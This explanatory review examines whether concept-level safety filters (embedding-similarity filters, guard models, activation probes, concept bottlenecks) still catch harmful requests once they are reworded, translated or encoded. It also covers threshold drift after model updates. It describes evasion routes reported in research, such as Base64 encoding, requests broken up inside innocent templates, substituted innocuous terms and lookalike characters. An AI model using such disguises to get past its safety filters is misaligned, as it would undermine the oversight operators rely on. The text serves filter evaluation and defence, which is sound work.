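# Do concept-level safety filters recognise harmful requests that have been reworded or disguised?

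## What is a concept-level safety filter, and when do two inputs mean the same thing?

A safety filter is a program that screens what people send to a generative AI system, or what the system produces, and blocks material the operator forbids. The simplest kind checks text against a list of banned words, so a user can get past it with a word that isn't listed. A concept-level safety filter is a learned classifier meant to block a category of meaning, such as weapon-making or sexual imagery, however someone words it. Developers run these filters beside chatbots and image generators because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been reliable enough on its own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues give this as a reason for monitoring requests to Google's Gemini models with separate classifiers in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

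The name "concept-level safety filter" implies that the filter's verdict depends on what an input means. Testing this requires knowing how the filter reaches a verdict and, which is harder, defining when two inputs have the same meaning. The running example is a harmless ban, in which an operator wants to block instructions for picking a lock.

### How a filter turns an input into a score

Some filters measure how similar an input is to a stored concept by comparing embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. Training tends to give related inputs vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles). *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) explains that Stable Diffusion's filter converts each finished picture into an embedding with CLIP,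 a model trained to give an image and its caption matching vectors. The filter compares this embedding with 17 fixed concept vectors and discards the picture if any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept. *Latent Guard* (2024) checks the text prompt instead, and blocks it if it is too close to any concept on a list. Under this scheme, the lock ban would be a single vector made from a phrase such as "picking a lock". *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) still uses the similarity technique, but to score pictures while the generator is working on them. Its library of concepts for nudity consists of one word.

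A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Meta. The model receives a numbered list of forbidden content categories with a description of each, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It starts its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a model that answers "Yes" or "No", and refines the score by adding up the probabilities of the different ways of writing each word. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard among the widely used guard models.

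Older classifiers work without the policy text. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers the rule from whatever the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with its own model, which takes the policy as an input each time and reasons from it before giving a label. An operator can then change the filter by editing the policy, a use that *SafePyramid* (2026) is meant to test. However, OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the reasoning takes time and computing power.

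A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. It needs far less computation than a full language model because the protected model already computes these numbers while processing the request. Each token (a word or piece of a word) produces one vector of activations. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the whole request. The best designs that Kramár and colleagues tested combine information from the tokens in more sophisticated ways, and they came close to the accuracy of a full language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

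Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from lists of permitted and forbidden topics, a method introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The classifier that monitors the protected model's replies updates its score at every token and stops the reply once the score crosses a threshold. Operators also combine filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to one that uses more.

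Most of these filters learn the pattern that best separates their training examples, without anyone specifying the concept itself. Alarming vocabulary can be a large part of that pattern. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open models and found that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign. A shopper's question about how burglars defeat cheap locks would be one such prompt.

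### From score to verdict

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that uses an embedding model to turn each request into a vector x of 384 numbers. In the simplest version, a classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, giving a raw score z = w·x + b. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability of harm, and the filter blocks the request if p reaches a threshold, by default 0.25.

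As an invented example, suppose "Give me instructions for picking a lock" gets z = 1.1. Then p = 0.75, and the filter blocks it. "Walk me through opening a lock with a pick" gets z = −1.4, so p = 0.20, and the filter lets it through, even though both requests are for the same thing.

Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch the second request too, but it would also block more harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter passes, also known as the false negative rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Take five harmful requests with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15, and five harmless ones with scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02:

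| Threshold | Harmful requests passed | Harmless requests blocked | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.12 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0% | 40% |

ROC-AUC summarises a filter's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of harmless inputs blocked as the threshold moves. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful input scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

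A filter with a high ROC-AUC on one set of requests may still do poorly on another set, or at the threshold its operator has chosen. The best version of Ahmed and colleagues' filter reached a ROC-AUC of 0.990 on their main test set. They then tested the filter on 60 harmful requests that an attack method had broken up and placed inside innocent-looking templates. It caught none of them at the default threshold and all 60 at a threshold of 0.03. The paper's figures for harmless prompts contradict one another, so it is unclear how many more false alarms the lower threshold would cause.

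Operators of large services choose thresholds mainly to limit false alarms, since nearly all of their traffic is harmless. If a million requests include 100 harmful ones, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate blocks about 10,000 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their cyberattack probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. The probe they selected blocked 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of benign security questions that resemble attacks, and it missed 8.6% of plainly worded short attacks. For two of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold by allowing the classifier to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

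### The property in question

Let f(x) be a filter's verdict on an input x. A concept-level filter should satisfy f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ are equivalent. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applies this requirement to guard models that judge a chatbot's replies, so a reply and all its paraphrases must receive the same label. The paper measures violations with the label flip rate, the share of inputs for which at least one equivalent version receives the opposite verdict. One guard model in the paper gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

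A filter can be consistent without being accurate. One that passes everything or blocks everything never changes its label when a request is reworded. Consistency is useful only if the filter also has tolerable miss and false alarm rates and changes its label when a small edit changes the meaning.

The answer depends on what "equivalent" means, and there are two reasonable definitions. Two inputs are semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing to a competent reader. They are functionally equivalent if they lead the protected model to produce materially the same output, whether or not a reader would call them paraphrases.

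Semantic and functional equivalence can differ when a request is written in a cipher. Suppose a user encodes the lock-picking request in a cipher that the chatbot can decode. Most people would see a string of nonsense, so the encoded request is not semantically equivalent to the original. But if the chatbot decodes it and explains how to pick the lock, the two requests are functionally equivalent. A filter that judges the string as an ordinary reader would can therefore let the request through, and the chatbot gives the forbidden instructions. Ahmed and colleagues measured a gap of this kind using Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Their filter caught only 7% of harmful prompts written in Base64, but it caught all 100 when they added a step that decodes the text first.

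Two requests can also mean the same thing to a reader but get different answers from the chatbot. A bilingual reader would see the same meaning in a request and its faithful translation, but the chatbot may give a useless answer to the translation if it handles that language badly.

Functional equivalence is the definition that matters for preventing harm, because the harm comes through the output. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image generators, applies this definition by counting a prompt as adversarial only if it passes the filter and yields a picture like the one the filter had blocked. However, whether two inputs are functionally equivalent depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decodes ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cannot. Upgrading the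 model without changing the filter therefore enlarges the set of inputs that the filter must recognise.

### Why equivalence is hard to establish

Most tests of rewording use paraphrases written by a language model, and these drift from the original meaning. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) defines a paraphrase strictly (same intent, same constraints, no requirements added or removed, same meaning) and uses a second step to discard candidates that don't fit. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) validates its paraphrases in three stages and also removes those that overlap too much with the original wording, since near-copies would make the test too easy. The checking is also unreliable. According to *SPARTA* (2025), the usual definition of a paraphrase as another expression of the same meaning is too broad for a language model to apply reliably.

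Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to judge which paraphrases kept the meaning, and checked it against sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the cut-off they used, people had also rated 64% of the accepted pairs as very similar. Only about a quarter of all the pairs in that check were true matches, so the judge probably does better on sentences that a model wrote as paraphrases. Still, the paper's own examples pair "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people through. If a guard model scores such a pair differently, the difference may not be an error by the guard model.

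Human checks help, but they don't give a clear yes or no either. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators scored whether reworded instructions required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. Raters in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that simple paraphrases kept the meaning of a text, but paraphrases from an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt did not. This complicates filter testing, because repeated rewriting is also a common way to search for inputs that get past a filter.

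The same words can mean different things in different contexts. One person who asks "How could I open my front door without the key?" wants lock-picking instructions, while another wants a locksmith's number. The cyberattack tests of Kramár and colleagues include conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns, along with matching ones that stay innocent, so whether two early messages have the same purpose can depend on what follows. The meaning of a reply can also depend on context. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the user instructs the model to replace sensitive terms with innocuous ones, so the reply looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier messages. They therefore judged each reply together with the conversation that produced it, which means the x in f(x) has to be the whole exchange.

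A disguise can also spoil the answer, in which case the disguised request was never functionally equivalent to the plain one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this. Grading a weapon recipe is difficult, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, applied eight methods of getting round the refusal, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only questions that the model did answer:

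tax = (accuracy without the disguise − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the disguise

Some methods of disguising a request have almost no effect on a model's accuracy. Others, especially those that rewrite the request heavily, cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. In one test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to be about bombs so that models would refuse them. To make sure that rewording had not made the problems unsolvable, they reworded them again with harmless things such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model still solved.

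The loss varies widely between disguises and is shrinking as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly when the questions were worded plainly, but 32.3% and 49% under two disguises. Zhu and colleagues measured an average relative loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, across 28 disguises and five sets of questions. With strong models, testers have to check case by case whether an elaborate disguise ruins the answer.

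Kramár and colleagues do check it. They include a rewritten attack in their test set only if an automated grader judges that the model's response to it is still harmful. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many such graders count any reply other than a refusal as harmful. They add that a filter that resembles the grader will look better than it is, because the two fail on the same inputs.

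### What an attacker can see, and which inputs a test should count

The more an attacker can learn about the filter, the more easily they can find an equivalent input that passes. An attacker with the weights (white-box or open-box access) can calculate which changes to the input would lower the score fastest. An attacker who sees only the scores can still use trial and error. If rewording the lock request lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.68, the attacker can tell that the change helped. An attacker who sees only whether the request was blocked or allowed learns much less from each attempt, because a block doesn't show how close the request came to passing.

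These levels can mix. The attacker in Yang and colleagues pays for each query to an online image generator and learns only whether it returns a picture, but can also experiment without limit on a local copy of the generator's text encoder or a similar one. An adaptive attack searches for inputs using knowledge of the filter or feedback from it, while a static test uses a fixed set of inputs prepared without any feedback from that filter.

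Average-case robustness depends on what share of rewordings get through the filter, weighted by how often people use them, such as the different ways people might ask for lock-picking instructions. Worst-case robustness depends on whether any equivalent version gets through. A filter can do very well on the first measure and fail the second. If each rewording has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 10 has about a 10% chance of success, and someone who tries 100 has about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from feedback should do better than these figures. For the same reason, the label flip rate tends to rise with the number of rewordings per input, so results from tests that used 5 rewordings per input are not comparable with results from tests that used 50.

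A sample of inputs is enough to estimate a filter's average performance, but finding its worst case requires a search. Rando and colleagues compare attacks on prompts with earlier work on image classifiers, which set precise limits on the attacker. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255, and automated methods reliably found the most damaging change within that limit. Prompts have no such limit, and researchers have not agreed on which transformations count as valid. Text is also harder to search than pixels, and in 2025 people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. If a search finds no way past a filter, a better or longer search may still find one.

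## What do small changes to an embedding tell us about a filter?

Rewording has no natural size limit, so some researchers change the embedding directly instead of the words. They take the vector for "Give me instructions for picking a lock", alter its numbers slightly, and check whether the filter still blocks it. This bounded change, called a geometric perturbation, takes almost no effort because nobody has to write a paraphrase or check its meaning. It can also simulate a model update that gives the same sentence a somewhat different vector while the filter stays the same.

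### Three tests on a linear classifier

The usual target is a linear classifier like the one that scored the two lock-picking requests earlier. Its score is w·z + b, where z is now the embedding.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number, with standard deviation σ, to each coordinate of the embedding. If ε is the vector of these numbers, the score changes by w·ε, which has mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖σ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Each input's score changes by a different random amount, so some harmless inputs end up scoring higher than harmful ones, which lowers ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC falls gradually as σ increases, because the typical change in score is proportional to σ.

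A fixed shift adds the same vector σv to every embedding, so every score changes by the same amount, σ(w·v). The ranking and ROC-AUC stay the same, but many inputs may now be on the wrong side of the old threshold. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) shows this on artificial data, where a shift left ROC-AUC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal became weaker relative to the noise.

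A rotation multiplies every embedding by the same matrix R. Since w·(Rz) equals (Rᵀw)·z, this has the same effect as keeping the embeddings fixed and changing the direction of the weights. No information is lost, because turning the weights along with the embeddings restores every original score. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) uses this property to keep a search database working after an upgrade, by fitting a rotation that maps the new model's vectors onto the old ones. If nobody corrects the weights, the damage depends on the angle. Tsatsos shows that if the harmful and harmless inputs form two equally round clouds, turning the line between their centres by an angle θ away from the weights multiplies the separation by cos θ, which leaves 98% of it at 10° and 87% at 30°.

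### A reported collapse and its arithmetic

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests to a toxicity filter. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic and half harmless, from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that people had rated for toxicity. Two Qwen language models turned the comments into embeddings of length 1, with 896 or 1,024 coordinates. The filter was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. They trained it on 7,000 comments and ran it, without retraining, on disturbed embeddings of 2,000 others.

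The undisturbed filter had a ROC-AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. This fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but at σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it stayed near 0.5 as σ increased further. At the largest σ, it was between 0.46 and 0.52 in all three tests. The filter's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. (The paper also reports that 38.4% of all test comments received a confident wrong verdict, which would make this share about 80%.) Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a routine model update could silently disable a filter, and that operators must retrain filters after every update.

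The abstract describes σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°. That is right for a fixed shift of length 0.02, but Gaussian noise adds a random number of that size to every one of 896 coordinates. The length of the whole noise vector is about

σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has length 1 and random noise is almost perpendicular to it, so the angle is arctan(0.60), or about 31°. Using the same σ for all three tests therefore compares changes of very different sizes:

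| Test | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 | Expected effect on ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31° | 77° | gradual fall |
| Fixed shift | at most 1.1° | at most 8.6° | almost none |
| Rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° | small, if the classes form round clouds |

The paper's explanation of the collapse has a problem too. It assumes a typical score of 1 and weights of length √896, and divides the squared score by the variance of the noise:

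1 / (896 × 0.02²) ≈ 2.79

Sahoo and colleagues write that classification degrades to chance below a ratio of about 3, but at a ratio of 2.79, noise would flip a typical verdict only about 5% of the time. The score is then √2.79 ≈ 1.67 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the verdict flips only if the noise exceeds the score in the opposite direction, which normally distributed noise does about 5% of the time. If the scores in each class also follow a bell curve, ROC-AUC would fall from 0.85 to about 0.80.

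The calculation leaves out that Sahoo and colleagues rescaled each coordinate by its standard deviation across comments before training, which could make the noise more harmful. The squares of an embedding's 896 coordinates add up to 1, so a coordinate's typical spread is at most 1/√896, or 0.033, and noise of 0.02 is at least 60% of the spread. Embeddings from a language model often share a large common component, which makes the spread smaller. If the average cosine similarity between two comments were 0.9, the typical spread would be 0.011 and the noise would be nearly twice that. Such noise could seriously damage a filter, but it would be as large as the differences between comments, so the result wouldn't show that the filter fails under tiny changes.

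Even this doesn't account for the sudden drop. If noise of σ = 0.01 lowers ROC-AUC by less than 5%, then noise 2.8 times as large should leave it at roughly 0.7, again assuming bell-shaped scores. The result for the fixed shift is even harder to explain, because adding the same amount to every score can't change the ranking. Sahoo and colleagues rescale each embedding to length 1 after the shift, but that makes almost no difference for shifts of this size. Something other than the perturbations they describe may have caused the collapse.

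The claim about confidence is better supported. Noise can flip the sign of a score without bringing it closer to zero, and logistic regression turns any score far from zero into a confident verdict. An operator who watches only average confidence could therefore miss a broken filter. Another claim, that instruction tuning makes toxic comments about 20% harder to separate from harmless ones, rests on comparing a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. The difference in size could explain the result just as well.

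### What real model updates do

An appendix to the paper acknowledges that real updates may change embeddings differently from these simulations. Tsatsos has since measured real updates by training probes on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' ROC-AUC on the main test set rose or fell by no more than 0.027, and the size of the angle did not predict the change. Part of the turn was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, so that part did not affect the scores.

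Some updates damage probes more than others. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open models and tested them after 12 kinds of update, across several layers and training runs. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, had little effect, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of at most 0.006. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, had a median loss of 0.037. After fine-tuning, 13.75% of the probes had a ROC-AUC below 0.70, a level that Duan treats as unusable. Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss, which suggests that the model still carried the information but in a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference. In one case, fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests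 lowered its probes' performance by 8.1 points, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

A model update can also make a probe's threshold unreliable while barely changing how well the probe ranks prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model and measured the false alarm rate again. Across 18 cases drawn from 16 public model updates, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. ROC-AUC, which measures the ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

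In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If harmless prompts' scores followed a bell curve, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations would produce the same increase. The opposite failure came from an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which cut the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. In seven of the ten cases with more false alarms, a base model was replaced with its chat version, and both received plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive. Updates from one chat model to the next may therefore cause trouble less often.

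The advice to check a filter after every update therefore has good support, though not from the collapse that Sahoo and colleagues report. The evidence from real updates does not justify their call for mandatory retraining, because many filters still rank inputs well after an update and some that fail need only a new threshold.

### Why distance doesn't track meaning

The noise test doesn't show how a filter handles rewording. A random step in 896 dimensions will almost certainly land on a vector that no sentence produces. Someone who types a request can't add noise to its embedding, so a failure on a noisy vector may never occur in use. A filter that passes the test may still fail on an equivalent request whose embedding is further from the original, such as a translation or a ciphered version.

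A sentence with a different meaning may also lie closer to the original in embedding space than a near-paraphrase does. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. These similarities correspond to angles of about 16° and 11°, so any limit wide enough to include the near-paraphrase would also include the negation. Gaussian noise at 31° would go well beyond both, although angles from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable.

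A small edit can reverse what a user is asking for. "Explain how to pick this lock" and "Don't explain how to pick this lock, just give me a locksmith's number" are on the same topic, and embedding similarity mostly captures topic, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025). A filter scores better on a noise test if it gives nearby points the same verdict, which would be a mistake for these two requests.

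Embeddings contain information about negation, but the similarity between whole vectors can obscure it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that match text with pictures and found that adding "not" moved a text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) found that similarity between sentence embeddings does not predict how they perform on specific tasks. They argue that linguistic information is in weighted combinations of coordinates. A probe learns such weights, so it could detect a negation that a filter would miss by comparing embeddings with a stored concept vector. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports improving the embeddings themselves by fine-tuning text encoders on examples written by a language model.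 A concept bottleneck, a classifier that decides from scores for named concepts, may still have the mismatch between distance and meaning if it computes those scores from an embedding.

*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) argues that a detector can be almost perfectly accurate even when its embeddings don't separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Mashaido and Das generated 40,000 sentences from templates, in four equal groups. They left one group clean, added instructions at the beginning or end of the sentences in two others, and disguised the fourth with lookalike letters, invisible characters, emoji and fragments of instructions. They then fine-tuned three small language models to tell the groups apart, and all three were about 99% accurate.

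For one of the three, DistilBERT, they measured the distances between embeddings. Clean and disguised prompts were 24.34 apart on average, but the closest pair was only 1.02 apart. Two clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average, so at least one disguised prompt was closer to a clean prompt than the average distance between clean prompts. Mashaido and Das call this "latent embedding collapse" and conclude that high accuracy had hidden a fragile representation.

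The closest pair is weak evidence for that conclusion. A minimum over so many pairs can depend on one odd sentence, and because the disguises were applied at random, some sentences in that group may have changed very little. The averages and spreads of the other distances are what one would expect if about 4% of the disguised prompts were among the clean ones and the rest were far away. DistilBERT's error rate was 0.7% across four equal groups, which would be 2.8% of the disguised group if all the errors fell there. Most of the overlapping prompts may therefore simply be ones that the detector got wrong, although Mashaido and Das describe the overlap as occurring despite correct predictions. If so, the distances add little to what the error rate already showed.

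### What geometric tests are good for

Geometric tests work best for comparisons in which the inputs stay the same and the model or filter changes. One useful quantity is the margin, the distance from an embedding to the boundary between the two verdicts. For a linear classifier whose threshold is a score of zero, it is

margin = |w·z + b| / ‖w‖

For a linear filter, the margin divided by σ, the noise's standard deviation, determines the chance that Gaussian noise will flip the verdict, so a tester can calculate that chance without adding any noise. If the margin is twice σ, about 2% of noisy copies cross the boundary. More complicated classifiers require sampling. Randomized smoothing also starts with sampling and uses the results to produce a certificate of robustness. Margins from two models are comparable only after adjusting for how widely each model spreads its embeddings.

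Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, stay closer to real text by using embedding distance only to choose replacement words. They tested two saved versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They generated up to 1,000 variants of each sentence by swapping words for near neighbours in an embedding space. One version classified 97.18% of the variants correctly and the other 96.60%. With single-letter typos, the figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. Both tests ranked the versions in the same order, which is what a developer needs from a quick, routine check that a new version isn't worse than the old one. The absolute figures are less informative, because near neighbours can include opposites, and swapping in an opposite may change the correct answer.

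The best-supported use is checking a probe after a model update. The operator stores a set of harmless prompts with their old scores, runs the prompts through the new model, and estimates the new false alarm rate from the average and spread of the new scores. Shire and Kim tested this across many layers of the updated models, counting a probe as damaged if its false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. The check flagged 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on changes in ROC-AUC flagged 2% of the damaged ones.

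The check works because it measures movement along the probe's own weights, which is more informative than similarity between whole representations. When Llama 3 was updated to Llama 3.1, the probe's false alarm rate roughly tripled, even though a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means identical, stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer Shire and Kim examined. *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a 2026 paper on moving probes between models, reports in its subtitle that "Better Alignment Does Not Mean Better Probe Transfer".

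Broad geometric measures can still reveal severe damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning the guard model Granite Guardian on entirely harmless data reduced its refusal rate from 85% to 0%, while the similarity between its old and new representations fell to zero. Subtler changes are harder to detect. The scanner in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses the geometry of a model's activations to detect altered safety training, and it classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly.

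If the false alarm rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold using the same stored prompts. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts, the rate returned to within about 2% of its target, but the share of harmful prompts caught did not always recover. This method also depends on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

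## Does building a classifier around named concepts make it more robust?

A filter can also split its decision into steps that people can name. Before deciding whether to block a request, it might estimate whether the person mentions a lock, asks for instructions, and wants to get in without a key. If rewording leaves those estimates unchanged, it shouldn't change the decision either.

There are two common ways to get named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and train the model to recognise them. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in a language model's activations without labels, and people name the patterns afterwards.

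### From concepts to a verdict

The model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predicts the concepts on a fixed list and then uses only those predictions to choose a label. If r(x) is the vector of concept scores and h is the final classifier, the verdict is

f(x) = h(r(x))

Two requests with the same concept scores must get the same verdict, even if their wording differs. An operator can also correct a wrong concept score by hand and see whether the verdict changes.

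However, r, which scores the concepts, is also a learned classifier, so wording may still affect its scores. It might give "Walk me through opening a lock with a pick" a low "asks for instructions" score for the same reasons that a filter with a single harm score would miss the request.

The list may also lack a concept that the decision needs. A filter with only the concepts "lock" and "instructions" can't distinguish picking a lock from fitting one. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this problem on pictures of robots by leaving the shape of the robot's feet off the list. Three of the designs pass extra information from the picture to the final classifier, so they could in principle have recovered the missing concept. None of them outperformed an ordinary neural network, even after the experimenters corrected every concept on the list.

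Extra information also weakens the guarantee, because wording can then affect the verdict without changing any concept score. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested for this by correcting or corrupting concept scores and measuring how much the model's accuracy changed. Accuracy changed more in models that scored higher on the paper's measure of integrity, which suggests that they relied more on the named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) considered six weaknesses, including leakage and fragility to perturbations, and found at least one in every design it reviewed.

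### A comparison on birds and objects

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a bottleneck helps. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that make a model detect a concept that is absent or miss one that is present, and found that existing bottleneck models were vulnerable. A 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues found that bottleneck models could be more accurate than ordinary ones under weak to moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that such studies differed in what they changed and where they measured robustness.

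To compare the two designs fairly, Zhang and colleagues built both classifiers on the same image network, ResNet-50, and tested them on pictures from the same image generator. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Partway through, it represents the picture as a list of concepts, each present or absent. Adding noise to the latent code gives a somewhat different picture, and flipping a concept changes that attribute in the picture. Both changes therefore produce an actual input for the classifier, unlike the noise added to embeddings in the previous section.

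They used three measures. The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts on the generator's list that change. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose label changes. Decision function sensitivity is the average distance the bottleneck model's own concept scores move. They tested pictures on which the two classifiers had originally agreed.

One set of tests used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with 15 concepts. These are some of the results:

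| Change | Concepts flipped | Labels changed, ordinary classifier | Labels changed, bottleneck model | Decision sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of size 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent noise of size 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
| One concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| Five concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| Ten concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

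The number of flipped concepts poorly predicts how many labels change. Latent noise of size 0.5 flipped fewer concepts than the test with five flips but changed more labels. It also moved the bottleneck model's scores further, and Zhang and colleagues found that how far the scores moved tracked label changes more consistently than the number of flipped concepts did.

The bottleneck model changed its label more often in all nine tests on birds. Each difference was significant when tested alone (p-values from 0.004 to 0.025), but running nine tests raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by chance. After correcting for this, only the difference at five flipped concepts remained significant (p = 0.032). The five repeats behind each test varied only the choice of pictures, so they don't show how much the gap would change after retraining both classifiers.

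On RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of objects and 18 concepts, the ordinary classifier and the bottleneck model were about equally robust. Latent noise changed at most about 0.02% of labels for either one, and flipping ten concepts changed about 6% for both. Zhang and colleagues then made the task harder by adding ten similar classes. Moderate latent noise now changed 9.9% of the ordinary classifier's labels and 7.4% of the bottleneck model's. But when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the bottleneck model did worse, with 12.2% of its labels changed compared with 9.1% for the ordinary classifier. Lengthening the list of concepts to 27 or 36 didn't give the bottleneck model a consistent advantage either.

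The differences were larger when an attacker chose the changes. Zhang and colleagues used an automated attack that follows gradients through both the generator and the classifier, and measured how many bird pictures still got the right label:

| What the attack changed | Attack size | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
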